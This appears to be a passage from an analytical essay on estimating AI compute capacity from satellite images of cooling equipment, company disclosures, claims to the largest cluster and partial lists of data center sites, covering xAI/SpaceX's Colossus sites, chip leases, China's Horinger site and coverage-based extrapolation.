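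Musk is not unusual in this. The Federation of American Scientists compared images of a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, with announcements by its builder, Khazna. On 21 April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete. An image from 3 April shows unfinished foundations, and what looks like the steel frame was only nearing completion in August. Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", but it had also promised operation by the third quarter of 2025 and later moved the first phase to December 2026.

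Images are better for tracking construction than for telling whether a finished building is in use, because little changes outside once the equipment is in place. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes using drone video and thermal images to help tell whether a building is in use. Ontiveros and colleagues also note a lag between when a data center is ready and when its GPUs are. An image of a completed building therefore gives the earliest plausible start date, and a lower bound needs to allow some time after it. For the first phase of Colossus 2, there were ten weeks between the October image and the end of the year.

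### Estimating a site from its cooling equipment

For many sites we have no chip count, and the best evidence is the cooling equipment. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat, so cooling capacity has to roughly match electrical capacity.

Epoch AI first identifies the type of cooling unit and counts the units. It then estimates the capacity of one unit from features visible from above, such as the number of fans, their diameter and the area the unit covers, using relationships fitted to the specifications of hundreds of products. The site's power follows:

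IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the equipment also removes heat from power supplies and lighting. The last step, converting IT power to H100e, requires knowing the chip type, which usually has to be inferred.

Google's data center in Omaha shows how accurate the cooling model can be. The site has seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each, from which the model calculates 210.5 MW of cooling. A permit lists the towers' water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute, which converts to 212 MW at the industry's usual 3 gallons per minute per cooling ton and 4,396 watts per ton.

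Not every site will come out so well. Product specifications allow for a true capacity up to twice as high or as low as the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Where Epoch AI had another figure to compare with, such as one based on a chip count, the model gave between 77% and 118% of it. That range is somewhat flattering, because Epoch AI had tuned the model on the same reference data after finding larger errors. For Colossus 1, the calculations gave anything from about 200 to 500 MW, against a published capacity of 300 MW, according to the Federation of American Scientists. (The report's author had worked on Epoch AI's satellite analysis, so this isn't an independent test.)

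Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that 80% of its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth, so the estimate divided by 1.4 could serve as the low end for step three. If the errors are symmetrical, there is about a 10% chance that the site's power is even lower.

Adding up the low end of every site's estimate can be far too cautious. Suppose a company has ten sites, each with an estimated 100 MW. The ten low ends add up to 714 MW. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and there is a 90% chance that the total is above roughly 920 MW. But the errors are unlikely to be fully independent. If the analysts have the cooling overhead wrong, or mistake one type of cooler for another at several sites of the same design, as they once did at a Microsoft site, the affected estimates will all be off in the same direction. A figure between 714 and 920 MW would be reasonable, but only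 714 MW should be called a lower bound.

Cooling is also better used as evidence for a ceiling, because a site can't run chips that it can't cool but may have cooling for chips that haven't arrived. In January 2026 Colossus 2 had an estimated 350 MW of cooling and 239 MW of running IT equipment. The spare 111 MW could have supported at most 44% of the second cluster. If the cooling estimate was right, the two Colossus sites had no more than about 680,000 H100e running at the end of 2025.

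### Carrying a bound from one date to another

Disclosures rarely fall on the date an estimator wants. If a fleet only grows, a lower bound for any earlier date also holds for the chosen date, as does an upper bound for any later date. The tightest range therefore runs from the highest of the earlier lower bounds to the lowest of the later upper bounds.

SpaceX has disclosed its capacity for dates before and after the end of 2025, but not for that date. Fortune's *SpaceX revenue surges 92% to $7.8 billion* (2026) gives 1.4 GW for mid-2026 and 0.4 GW a year earlier. EconoTimes' *SpaceX Reports 1.7 Gigawatts of Compute Capacity as Sites Expand* (2026) adds the figure for September.

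| Date | SpaceX's nameplate capacity | Running IT power, Epoch AI's estimate | Running H100e, Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2025 | 0.4 GW | 278 MW | 200,000 |
| End of 2025 | not disclosed | 579 MW | 554,000 |
| Around 1 April 2026 | 1.0 GW | 830 MW | 832,000 |
| Mid-2026 | 1.4 GW | 1,286 MW | 1,388,000 |
| 30 September 2026 | 1.7 GW | – | – |

The undisclosed figure should therefore lie between 0.4 and 1.0 GW. The range is wide because the gap between two carried bounds equals the fleet's growth between their dates. OpenAI's disclosures have the same problem. It reported 0.6 GW for the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW for the end of 2025, which bounds its mid-2025 capacity only to within a factor of about three. The dated images of the Colossus sites give tighter bounds, with 487,000 H100e in October 2025 and 832,000 in April 2026.

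SpaceX's figures are higher than Epoch AI's on every date, although they cover less equipment. If Colossus 1 has standard servers, the clusters that SpaceX described as running by the spring of 2026 would draw about 740 MW by the nameplate definition. The rest of the reported 1.0 GW probably came from chips that SpaceX had installed but not yet started for the next phase, which was to add over 400 MW. Nameplate capacity can therefore exceed the capacity running on the same day, so it is not a safe lower bound, though it is a safe upper bound on the capacity running at earlier dates.

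The 1.7 GW reported for 30 September is a lower bound on what SpaceX has installed in December 2026. On its August earnings call, SpaceX (2026) expected to end the year with over 2 GW, and in October its finance chief projected 2.5 to 3 GW, but neither forecast is a lower bound.

The carrying rule fails when a fleet shrinks, which can happen without anyone retiring a chip. At Colossus 1, a floor of 276,000 H100e for July 2025 would have been false in September, when the cooling work had taken a quarter of the site offline. The rule also works only for bounds. Epoch AI's estimate for 13 January 2026 was still 554,000 H100e, but this was a best guess from an image, so it isn't a ceiling for two weeks earlier. That is why Epoch AI still allows for up to 714,000 at the two sites.

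The rule can fail for counts by user, because a company can lease its compute to others. Even the cautious lower bound of 487,000 H100e for SpaceXAI at the end of 2025 might not have held by the following summer. If SpaceX had stopped building in April but still signed its May leases, its own lab would have been left with about 316,000 H100e.

### Counting each chip once

Because of the 2026 leases, the same Colossus chips appear in several companies' totals. Anthropic's agreements cover about 325,000 GPUs across the two sites, according to a SpaceX statement quoted in *SpaceX*, robonomics' newsletter analysis of the prospectus. Colossus 1 accounts for 230,000 of these, so some 95,000 must be at Colossus 2. If those 95,000 are all Blackwells, Anthropic rents about 516,000 H100e in total. Epoch AI reports that Google agreed to rent another 110,000 GPUs from October. These are presumably Blackwells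 too, equivalent to about 278,000 H100e.

The table below applies both leases to the chips running in June 2026. It leaves out a smaller deal with the startup Reflection AI, as well as everything SpaceX has added since.

| Company | By owner (H100e) | By user, before Google's lease | By user, after Google's lease |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX and its lab | 1,388,000 | 872,000 | 594,000 |
| Anthropic | 0 | 516,000 | 516,000 |
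| Google | 0 | 0 | 278,000 |
| Total | 1,388,000 | 1,388,000 | 1,388,000 |

Adding SpaceX's figure from the first column to the tenants' figures from the last gives 2.18 million H100e, 57% more than exists. For a country or the world, the simplest way to avoid this double counting is to count by owner and ignore leases. For a single lab, the estimator has to subtract the compute its parent company rents out and add the compute the lab rents from others.

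Assigning shared compute to the right lab requires the details of the contract. Epoch AI put SpaceXAI's share in mid-2026 at around 1.1 million H100e, after deducting Colossus 1 but not the part of Colossus 2 that Anthropic also uses. Deducting those 95,000 GPUs as well leaves about 870,000 H100e. The split also depends on the date. According to the prospectus text quoted in Willison (2026), Anthropic's capacity ramps up over May and June, and either party can end the agreements with 90 days' notice. Half a million H100e could therefore move from one lab's total to another's within a quarter without any change to the hardware.

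### Why the method works worse for OpenAI

At the end of 2025 OpenAI had almost three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, but the sum of its known clusters would have been lower than SpaceXAI's. Its best-documented campus was Stargate Abilene. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) judged from a 26 September image that two of the buildings were likely fully operational. Each had 147 MW of facility power, which at the site's usual ratio of IT to facility power gives about 206 MW of IT power for the pair. If the buildings were full of GB200s, they held around 250,000 H100e, or 14% of OpenAI's estimated 1.74 million.

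The rest was spread across sites that OpenAI rented from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Analysts may know such a site in detail, including its cooling units, but not know who uses it, because rental arrangements are often secret. If Microsoft owns the site, they can count its chips toward a lower bound for Microsoft or for the world, but not for OpenAI. Renting therefore loosens the lower bound on a user's compute far more than the one on an owner's.

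How close a floor comes to the true total depends on the share of the fleet at sites the estimator can document and attribute, and on the share of those sites' capacity that remains after taking the low end of each range. Better images and filings raise the second share, but the first depends mostly on how concentrated the fleet is. A lab with two giant campuses can have a floor at 87% of its total, while a lab with dozens of rented halls may have one at 14% after the same amount of work. Anthropic, with much of its compute at Amazon's Project Rainier, falls between them. The 13 large US sites on Epoch AI's list in November 2025 held about 2.5 million H100e, roughly 15% of what chip makers had delivered worldwide.

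How concentrated a company's compute is also changes over time. In *Elon Is Doing It Again*, Knuhtsen, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel (2026) count 3.6 GW that SpaceX is building across several sites, some of them new. A lower bound for SpaceX that covers only Memphis will miss more of its compute as those sites open.

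## What a claim to the largest cluster does and does not bound

A sum of known clusters puts no limit on the clusters missing from the list. A claim to have the world's largest cluster seems to offer one, because it covers every cluster, listed or not. If the claim is true and the cluster has size M, no other cluster is larger than M. If the known clusters add up to K, and there are n others that nobody has listed, then:

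total ≤ K + n × M

But the claim gives no information about n, and if n can be any number, the total has no upper bound.

Even a good value for n gives a loose ceiling, because the formula treats every unlisted cluster as if it were as large as the largest one. Epoch AI estimated that at the end of March 2026 the sites on its list had 5.2 million H100e running, out of 20.2 million that chip makers had sold early enough to be in use. The largest site, Amazon's New Carlisle campus, had about 690,000. If there were 100 unlisted sites, the ceiling would be 5.2 million + 100 × 690,000, or about 74 million, nearly four times the 20.2 million sold.

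The formula is more useful in reverse, for finding the minimum number of missing sites when the total is known from chip sales. Here the minimum is (20.2 million − 5.2 million) ÷ 690,000, which rounds up to 22. The real number must be much higher, since few sites are close to the record size.

A thorough search for large sites limits the total more tightly than a claim to the largest cluster does. If analysts are confident that they have found every site above some size t, they can replace M with t. If t is 200,000 H100e, the ceiling for 100 unlisted sites falls from 74 million to 25 million H100e.

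A company knows the size of its own clusters but usually has to guess at its rivals', so "this is our largest cluster" is a more reliable claim than "this is the world's largest". To put a ceiling on that company's fleet, an estimator needs the first claim and a limit on how many clusters the company has.

### Records without a number

When a company says it has beaten the record but doesn't give a size, the old record is a lower bound on the new cluster's size. In September 2025 Microsoft presented a site in Wisconsin as the world's most powerful AI data center. Tom's Hardware noted that the company promised "hundreds of thousands" of Nvidia chips but gave no exact number. The site wasn't running yet, and CRN's *Microsoft Unveils ‘World’s Most Powerful AI Datacenter,’ President Brad Smith Says* gave early 2026 as the opening date.

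The lower bound depends on whether Microsoft was comparing the site with those running at the announcement or at its opening. By Epoch AI's estimates, the largest site running in September 2025 had 300,000 H100e. By April 2026, when the Wisconsin site had an estimated 450,000, New Carlisle had reached 690,000, and two other sites were also ahead. So the claim holds for sites running on the day of the announcement, but not for those running when the Wisconsin site opened. An estimator who used the second reading would have set the lower bound about 50% above the site's estimated capacity.

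The old record is usually an estimate too. Epoch AI expects 80% of its figures for record-holding sites to be within a factor of 1.3 of the true value, so a careful lower bound based on the September record would be about 230,000 H100e.

Claims stated as multiples of a record are harder to use. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said the site would deliver ten times the performance of the fastest supercomputer of the day, which Tom's Hardware took to mean Colossus. Ten times what Colossus 1 had running that month would be about 2.1 million H100e, more than any site has today. Nadella probably had a different machine or measure of speed in mind, and nobody can turn the statement into a bound without knowing which.

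### The wording of the claim

Most claims to be the largest come with a qualifier, and each qualifier removes some clusters from the comparison.

| Wording | What could still be larger |
|---|---|
| Largest announced, or largest known | A cluster whose owner has not disclosed it |
| Largest publicly available | A cluster that a company keeps for its own use |
| Largest on a single network | Several clusters that train one model together |
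| Largest for training | A cluster that serves users |
| Largest building | A campus of several smaller buildings |
| Largest by number of chips | A cluster with fewer but faster chips |
| Will be the largest | Anything that opens or expands first |

Some claims about the largest clusters are limited in more than one way. TechNode (2026) reported that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI developer, plans to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia, which would be among the largest known clusters of Huawei chips. That comparison covers only one maker's chips and only publicly known clusters. DeepSeek also intends to use the chips for inference, so a claim about the largest training cluster would exclude them. In August 2026, Envision (2026), a Chinese energy technology company, announced "the world's largest single AI data center building" on a campus designed to grow beyond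 2 GW. The claim applies to one building, and the 2 GW is the planned size of the whole campus, so neither gives the computing capacity running there.

Which data center is largest can depend on the measure. In early November 2026, Amazon and SpaceX could both have correctly claimed the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* put Amazon's New Carlisle first with 1,037 MW of IT power and SpaceX's Colossus 2 second with 946 MW. Colossus 2 had more computing capacity, with about 1.1 million H100e against roughly 820,000 at New Carlisle. New Carlisle was also well ahead by number of chips, with over a million if most of them were Trainium2s, because each Trainium2 has about a quarter of the speed of a Blackwell.

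Records also go out of date quickly. In Epoch AI's data, the record for computing capacity passed from a Microsoft site in Atlanta to New Carlisle in December 2025, to Meta's Prometheus site in February 2026, back to New Carlisle in March and back to Prometheus in May. Some of the gaps were smaller than the errors in the estimates, so the true order may have been different. In February, for example, Prometheus took the lead with 490,000 H100e against New Carlisle's 470,000.

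### Google's Oklahoma claim

On 11 May 2022 Google announced a cluster of TPU v4 chips in Oklahoma. *Google Cloud unveils world's largest publicly available ML hub* (Gupta and Sapozhnikov, 2022) gives the cluster's peak speed as 9 exaFLOP/s and says "we believe" this makes it the largest such hub by cumulative computing power. The post says each pod, a group of chips on one fast network, has 4,096 chips, but doesn't give the number of pods. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said there were eight, in remarks quoted by The Next Platform.

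These numbers are consistent. Eight pods of 4,096 chips make 32,768 chips, and at the TPU v4's rated 275 teraFLOP/s they come to 9.0 exaFLOP/s. That rating is for 16-bit numbers, and the chip is no faster at 8 bits, so the hub had about 4,600 H100e. Someone who assumed that the TPU v4, like the H100, runs twice as fast at 8 bits would get 9,100.

The claim therefore gives a lower bound of 32,768 chips for Google's fleet once all eight pods were running. That may have been shortly after the announcement, since Data Center Dynamics reported that Google was still installing them. According to the post, Google also trained its PaLM language model on two TPU v4 pods. Those may be among the eight, so an estimator shouldn't add them to the total.

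The claim gives no upper bound for Google, because "publicly available" limits the comparison to hubs that outside customers can rent. Google could have had a larger cluster for its own researchers without making the claim false. According to Data Center Dynamics, Pichai also expected Google to have "dozens" of TPU v4 pods soon. Two dozen would be about 98,000 chips, three times the number in Oklahoma, which suggests that most of Google's TPU v4s were going elsewhere. Google also had older TPUs.

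If true, the claim would cap each public hub run by another company at 9 exaFLOP/s. But Google had no way to see inside its competitors' data centers, which is presumably why it wrote "we believe". The post also quotes an analyst from the research firm IDC who shared this belief, but the only evidence in the quotation is a survey of 2,000 IT decision makers about why AI projects fail.

### Estimating the total from the largest

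Instead of a bound, an estimator might want a best guess at the total based on the largest cluster. This requires an assumption about how quickly sizes fall from one rank to the next. Rankings of cities and companies often roughly follow a power law, in which the i-th largest has size M/i^b. The exponent b measures how concentrated the distribution is. With b = 1, the second cluster is half the size of the first and the tenth is a tenth of its size. The total for N clusters is then:

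total = M × (1 + 1/2^b + 1/3^b + … + 1/N^b)

| b | Total for 100 clusters | Total for 1,000 clusters |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 18.6M | 61.8M |
| 1 | 5.2M | 7.5M |
| 1.5 | 2.4M | 2.5M |

The total for 100 clusters varies almost eightfold between the top and bottom rows. The number of clusters greatly affects the total when b is 0.5 but hardly affects it when b is 1.5, because the small clusters then add almost nothing.

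The size of the largest cluster, M, doesn't determine which row is right, because it only sets the scale of the formula and is compatible with any values of b and N. Estimating b requires the sizes of at least two clusters of known rank, and in practice many more.

A power law can be fitted to the top five sites, which Epoch AI now puts at 1,246, 1,037, 824, 676 and 636 MW of IT power. The best fit has an exponent b of 0.44, which implies a total of about 28 GW for the 99 sites Epoch AI tracks. Their combined IT power is actually 15.7 GW. Even if 20 of the sites weren't running yet, the predicted total would be 24 GW. To match the actual total, b would have to be about 0.63. The largest sites are closer in size than they would be if one power law held for the whole list, so a fit to the top sites overstates the rest.

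The fit is also unstable. For the top three sites alone, b was about 0.2 in early November. It rose to nearly 0.4 later that month because Epoch AI raised its estimate for Colossus 2, while the other two estimates stayed the same.

### Why the German tank formula doesn't help

There is a well-known method for estimating a total from a maximum. In the Second World War, Allied statisticians estimated how many tanks Germany had built from the serial numbers on captured ones. If the numbers run from 1 to N without gaps, and k tanks fall into Allied hands at random, with m as the highest number among them, a good estimate is:

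N ≈ m + m/k − 1

For example, if the highest of four serial numbers is 60, the estimate is 60 + 15 − 1 = 74 tanks.

The formula works because tanks are numbered consecutively, so a tank numbered 60 implies that the factory has already numbered 59 others. A cluster's size doesn't imply that other clusters exist, since a company can build a single site with a million chips. Known clusters are also far from a random sample, because analysts look for the largest first and companies publicize the ones they are proud of.

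Another problem is that the formula, applied to cluster sizes, would estimate the size of the largest cluster, which a true record claim already gives, rather than the total size of all clusters. It could estimate how many chips a maker had produced if the maker numbered them consecutively and a random sample of the serial numbers leaked.

### How the record compares with the world total

If the world total were a fixed multiple of the largest site, it could be estimated without the distribution of sizes. The table below checks whether the multiple is fixed. The March 2025 total is rough and assumes that the world total grew 3.3-fold over the following year, in line with its trend since 2022. The late 2025 total, from Epoch AI, counts chips delivered to customers, including some not yet running. The December 2026 total is the 15.7 GW on Epoch AI's list, converted at roughly 1,000 H100e per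 megawatt and divided by the list's estimated coverage of 46%.

| Date | Largest site (H100e) | World total (H100e) | Total ÷ largest |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of March 2025 | 200,000 | 6 million | 31 |
| Late 2025 | 370,000 | 15 million | 41 |
| End of March 2026 | 690,000 | 20.2 million | 29 |
| Early December 2026 | 1,475,000 | 34 million | 23 |

Epoch AI estimates its coverage at 30% to 79%, so the last multiple could be from 14 to 35. The multiple has stayed within a factor of about two on the central figures, which is good enough for a sanity check.

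The reason for this rough stability is that the record for computing capacity at a single site has grown at the same rate as the world total. In June 2026 Epoch AI found that the record had grown 3.3-fold a year since August 2024, doubling every seven months. But this finding rests on about ten data points, and when Epoch AI repeatedly varied them at random to reflect their likely errors, the growth rate ranged from 2.3-fold to 5.1-fold a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which covered a longer period, found a doubling time of nine months. In September Epoch AI reported that the record measured by IT power had doubled every ten months since mid-2024. Together, the seven-month and ten-month figures imply that computing capacity per megawatt at record sites is improving by about 40% a year.

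The trend can help in judging a claim. Musk's gigawatt claim for Colossus 2 in January 2026 implied about 1.4 million H100e, more than twice the 650,000 at the top of Epoch AI's 90% prediction interval for the largest site that month. Epoch AI fitted this trend later, partly to data from after January, but an estimator at the time could have seen that the claim implied nearly four times the previous October's 370,000.

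The capacity of the largest cluster grows in jumps, while the world total grows steadily as makers ship chips every week. In June, Epoch AI expected no site to have meaningfully more capacity than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. Several very large sites should then open within months of each other. One of them, in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, is estimated to have 3.5 million H100e in November 2027. Colossus 2 has grown from 1.1 million to nearly 1.5 million H100e since the forecast, and no other site has passed it.

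If that forecast is right, multiplying the largest cluster's size by a fixed ratio will soon fail as a way to estimate the world total. If Colossus 2 stays at its present size until September 2027, multiplying by 29, the ratio from March 2026, would give a total of 43 million H100e, while the trend in the total implies about 120 million. Two months later, when Cedar Rapids is due to reach its full size, the same method would give about 100 million, more than double the earlier estimate, because of one building project.

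### Horinger and China's largest sites

Huawei, China's biggest developer of AI chips, has a data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has 81,000 H100e running, or 7% of the compute at Colossus 2. That share is about 5.5% after the recent increase at Colossus 2. Epoch AI has no disclosed chip count for the Horinger site, so the estimate depends on a chain of inferences.

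The campus has three zones of nearly identical buildings. Cottier and Bye excluded one zone because it has too few cooling towers for dense AI servers. In the other two, they found four complete buildings with enough cooling for a combined 286 MW of IT power. Three of these seemed to be running. Water vapor appeared to be rising from a cooling tower in one satellite image, and in others the fans had colored "ghosts", which form when an object moves while the image is being taken. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* multiplies the capacity of those three buildings by 76%, the reported share of racks in use across the wider development zone, to get 170 MW.

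Cottier and Bye assume that Huawei filled each building with the chips it had been selling four months earlier. This gives about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, at 0.76 H100e each, and 8,000 older 910Bs. Their 90% interval for the site runs from 36,000 to 141,000 H100e. The occupancy figure alone could change the estimate a lot. If the racks in these three buildings are full, the same calculation gives about 107,000 H100e.

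Cottier and Bye searched China's main data center hubs, examined several contenders closely, and concluded that two of them probably match or slightly exceed Horinger. One is a Huawei site in Wuhu. The other is a campus in Ulanqab built by the data center operator VNET and possibly used by TikTok's owner, ByteDance. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* puts this campus at 108,000 H100e, a third more than Horinger but well within Horinger's interval. So M for China is probably around 100,000 H100e, unless the search missed a much larger site.

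A site's rank by power is a poor guide to its rank by compute in China, because Chinese companies use such different chips. Alibaba's site in Zhangbei has 169 MW of IT power, almost the same as Horinger, but Epoch AI's *Alibaba Zhangbei* estimates only 32,000 H100e. The estimate assumes the site uses Nvidia's H20, a chip that Nvidia slowed down to comply with US export rules. Epoch AI's June data listed the same site at 130,000 H100e, which would have made it larger than Horinger.

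Horinger is good evidence that China's largest sites were far smaller than America's in 2026. Even the upper end of the interval for Horinger's compute is a tenth of Colossus 2's. The gap may narrow only slowly, since Epoch AI projects 141,000 H100e at Horinger in early 2028 and 341,000 at the VNET campus in late 2027.

A claim to the largest cluster is much weaker evidence about China's total. The ratio between two countries' largest sites equals the ratio between their totals only if both have the same number of sites and the same distribution of sizes. Suppose that China and the US each have 100 sites whose sizes follow a power law, and that the largest is the VNET campus in China and Colossus 2 in the US.

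| b in China | b in the US | China's total | US total | China as a share of the US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 2.0 million | 7.7 million | 26% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.0 million | 27 million | 7% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.56 million | 27 million | 2% |

With the same 7% gap between the largest sites, the figure for the countries could be anywhere from 2% to 26%. Other evidence suggests that China's compute is widely spread. If the ministry's total for mid-2026 is 2.2 million H100e, as calculated above, holding it would take more than 20 sites as large as the VNET campus. Horinger had also used only about 11% of the 910C chips that Huawei had sold.

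Some of the compute that Chinese companies use is outside China. ServerNews (2026), a Russian technology site citing the South China Morning Post, puts the foreign capacity they can reach through cloud services in 2026 at about 1 million H100e, which is 12 times the size of Horinger. This capacity counts toward the compute Chinese companies use but not toward the compute located in China, so satellite images of Inner Mongolia won't show it.

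### Z.AI's gigawatt site

One report could overturn the ranking of China's sites. In July 2026 Bloomberg reported that Z.AI (formerly Zhipu), the Chinese developer of the GLM models, had finished building a 1 GW data center that used only Chinese chips. According to Tom's Hardware's *Z.ai powers up a 1-gigawatt AI data center*, Bloomberg's source was one unnamed person familiar with the matter, and only part of the site was switched on.

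If 1 GW is the site's IT power, and its chips deliver as much compute per megawatt as Horinger's, the site would have about 480,000 H100e when full. If 1 GW is facility power, with a PUE of 1.4, it would have about 340,000. Either figure is at least three times the estimate for the VNET campus, and too far above Horinger's interval for estimation errors to explain the difference.

However, the site was almost certainly not full in July, because it is much easier to finish a gigawatt's worth of buildings and power connections than to fill them with chips. A gigawatt of IT power would take around 660,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, nearly three quarters of all the company had sold by the end of March. The Horinger and VNET sites seem to have used most of the rest. Z.AI may have bought other Chinese chips, but those are in short supply too.

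Z.AI would not have to fill the facility to match its rivals. With chips like Horinger's, it would need only 170 MW running to match Horinger and about 230 MW to match the VNET campus, less than a quarter of the reported capacity. "Part of the facility" could easily mean that much, but it could also mean a single hall. The best clue is the size of Z.AI's clusters. According to TechNode's summary of the report, Z.AI has several with more than 10,000 chips each. Ten thousand 910Cs amount to 7,600 H100e, less than a tenth of Horinger. A source who wanted to impress would probably have mentioned a cluster of 100,000 chips if there had been one.

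The source may well have wanted to impress. In *Zhipu shares surge 37% as firm builds giant data centre*, Chang (2026) reported a strong investor reaction to the news. The possible motive is a reason to wait for a second source, though it doesn't make the report false. In a comparison published almost four months later, Cottier and Bye still named only two likely rivals to Horinger, but their conclusion covers only the sites they reviewed.

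For now, the Z.AI site should count as zero in a lower bound for China, because nobody has published a figure for the part that is running. A best guess for China's largest site can stay near 100,000 H100e. An upper bound on M has to allow for the Z.AI site, which raises the bound to about 480,000 and makes the allowance for each unlisted site in K + n × M more than four times as large. A satellite image that showed the cooling equipment would narrow the range considerably.

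## Extrapolating from a partial list or an old figure

A sum of known clusters is only a floor, and a claim to the largest cluster adds little to it. To get from a partial list to a best guess at the whole, an estimator has to judge how much the list misses. Coverage is the share of the true total that a list accounts for. If the listed sites add up to K and the coverage is c, then:

total = K ÷ c

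If a list contains 2 million H100e and covers 25% of the total, the total is 8 million. The difficulty is in estimating coverage, and the same error matters more when coverage is low. Assuming 80% coverage when the truth is 90% makes the estimate 12.5% too high, while assuming 10% when the truth is 20% makes it twice the true total.

### The 10–20% estimate for March 2025

For *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders, Rahman and Heim compiled a list of about 500 AI supercomputers that started running between 2019 and early 2025. They searched Google in consecutive 12-day windows, used a language model to extract machine names from more than 20,000 web pages, and drew on existing lists such as the Top500. They included a machine if it had at least 1% of the performance of the leading machine at the time.

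In March 2025, the running machines on the list had about 850,000 H100e in the US, 110,000 in China and 50,000 in the European Union. That is roughly 1.0 million, and other countries would add a few percent. Pilz and his co-authors estimate that the list covers 10–20% of the world's AI supercomputer performance, which implies a total of 5 to 10 million H100e. Even if every entry on the list is correct, the uncertainty about coverage alone leaves the total uncertain by a factor of two.

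The authors compared their list with four outside figures.

| Compared with | On the list | Outside figure | Implied coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips produced through 2024 | 1.2 million | 9.6–13.1 million | 9–12.5% |
| Chips held by eight large companies | 0.34 million | 2.09–2.47 million | 14–16% |
| China's 16-bit capacity, end of 2024 | 146 EFLOPS | 725 EFLOPS | 20% |
| Systems behind the 25 largest training runs | 12 | 25 | 48% |

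The comparison with production counts chips rather than compute. Google's TPUs make up at least 4 million of the chips produced, and the list includes fewer than 4% of them, which lowers its average coverage. But a TPU v4 equals only 0.14 H100e. If the average TPU of the period equaled between 0.14 and 0.3 H100e, weighting every chip by its speed raises the coverage to roughly 14–23%. This is consistent with the rough world total of 6 million H100e used above for March 2025, which implies 17%. The true total was therefore probably closer to 5 million H100e than 10 million.

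The company comparison is not fully independent of the production check, because both use the same H100 shipment estimates. Pilz and colleagues had no chip count for Microsoft, so they applied its estimated 19% share of Nvidia's revenue to those estimates. If the estimates are wrong, both checks are wrong in the same direction.

For China, the outside figure came from the research firm IDC. Its 725 EFLOPS for the end of 2024 is close to the 748 EFLOPS that China's industry ministry reported for March 2025, though the two may share sources. The list covered between 10% and 14% of IDC's total from 2020 to 2023, then 20% in 2024, because the Chinese total on the list grew 3.5-fold that year while IDC's grew 1.7-fold. An analyst who had applied the 2023 coverage of 10% to the 2024 list would have estimated 1,460 EFLOPS, twice IDC's figure.

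### Epoch AI's list of sites

Epoch AI has since retired that dataset in favor of its list of data center sites, which relies on satellite images and permits as well as news. The new list started in November 2025 with the 13 large US sites mentioned above. Epoch AI estimated that their 2.5 million H100e made up about 15% of the compute delivered worldwide. By mid-September 2026 the list had 86 sites, and Epoch AI estimated its coverage at 44%, then at 46% by 3 December.

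The 15% is a share of delivered chips, while the 46% is a share of deployed ones. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that makers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, of which 16 million were deployed if chips took one quarter to deploy and 12 million if they took two. A list with 3 million H100e would have covered 15% of the total sold, but 19–25% of the total deployed.

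Higher coverage has not made the total much more certain. The sites on the December list have about 15.7 million H100e, at the rough conversion used above. Dividing by the ends of Epoch AI's 90% interval for coverage, 79% and 30%, gives a world total between 20 and 52 million. The top of this range is 2.6 times the bottom, a wider spread than the older list gave, though the older range had no stated probability and may have been too narrow. A longer list does raise the minimum world total, which is about 15.7 million H100e if the site estimates are right.

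The growth of such a list is also a poor guide to how fast the world's compute is growing. Epoch AI's list grew about sixfold between November 2025 and December 2026, while compute running worldwide grew a little less than threefold. The rest of the increase came from Epoch AI adding sites it had not tracked before.

### Why scaling the world total is circular

Epoch AI calculates its coverage by dividing the compute on its list by a world total estimated from chip sales. Call that total S. Scaling the list back up then gives:

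K ÷ (K ÷ S) = S

The result equals the chip sales estimate whatever the list contains. If Epoch AI had missed half of the sites on its list, K and the coverage would both be half as large, and the total would still be 34 million. So an analyst who presents "34 million from scaling up known sites" and "34 million from chip sales" as two estimates that agree has counted one estimate twice.

Scaling a partial list by its coverage adds information only if the coverage figure was not derived from the total being estimated. The figure could come from an earlier date, a similar group of owners, or the overlap between two lists. Using either of the first two means assuming that coverage is the same across dates or groups, which is often false.

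### Which sites end up on a list

The list in *Trends in AI Supercomputers* covers some companies far better than others. The last column below shows the estimate for each company, assuming the average coverage of 15%.

| Company | Reported chips | On the list | Coverage | Estimate at 15% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | 350,000 | 149,000 | 43% | 993,000 |
| Microsoft | 475,000–855,000 | 118,000 | 14–25% | 787,000 |
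| Google (H100s bought in 2024) | 170,000 | 8,000 | 5% | 53,000 |
| ByteDance | 310,000 | 8,000 | 3% | 53,000 |
| Apple | 180,000 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

The reported figures are uncertain, but the differences are too large for that to matter. Dividing by the average coverage gives about the right number of chips for Microsoft, almost three times the right number for Meta, and a sixth of the right number for ByteDance. For Apple, any coverage figure would give an estimate of zero, because the listed count is zero.

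Pilz and colleagues give several reasons for the gaps in their list. Chip sellers such as Nvidia and AMD attract customers by publicizing successful projects, while Google and other large cloud companies keep their own chips in-house and have little reason to describe more than a few big clusters. Some companies stay quiet so that competitors can't judge their position. Chinese companies may want to avoid attention from US regulators, especially if they have smuggled chips. The search terms also biased the list, because they included "H100 cluster" and "A100 cluster" but nothing for TPUs. The list includes 20–37% of all H100s and H200s, but none of Nvidia's H20s, the version made for China.

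The training-run comparison had the highest coverage, 48% (12 of 25 models), because developers talk about the machines they used to train their famous models. Even that figure overstates the list's coverage. Three of the 12 matches are on the list only because a developer described the training run, and another three are Llama models that Meta presumably trained on the same one or two clusters. The list has no matching machine for any of the three Anthropic models in the comparison.

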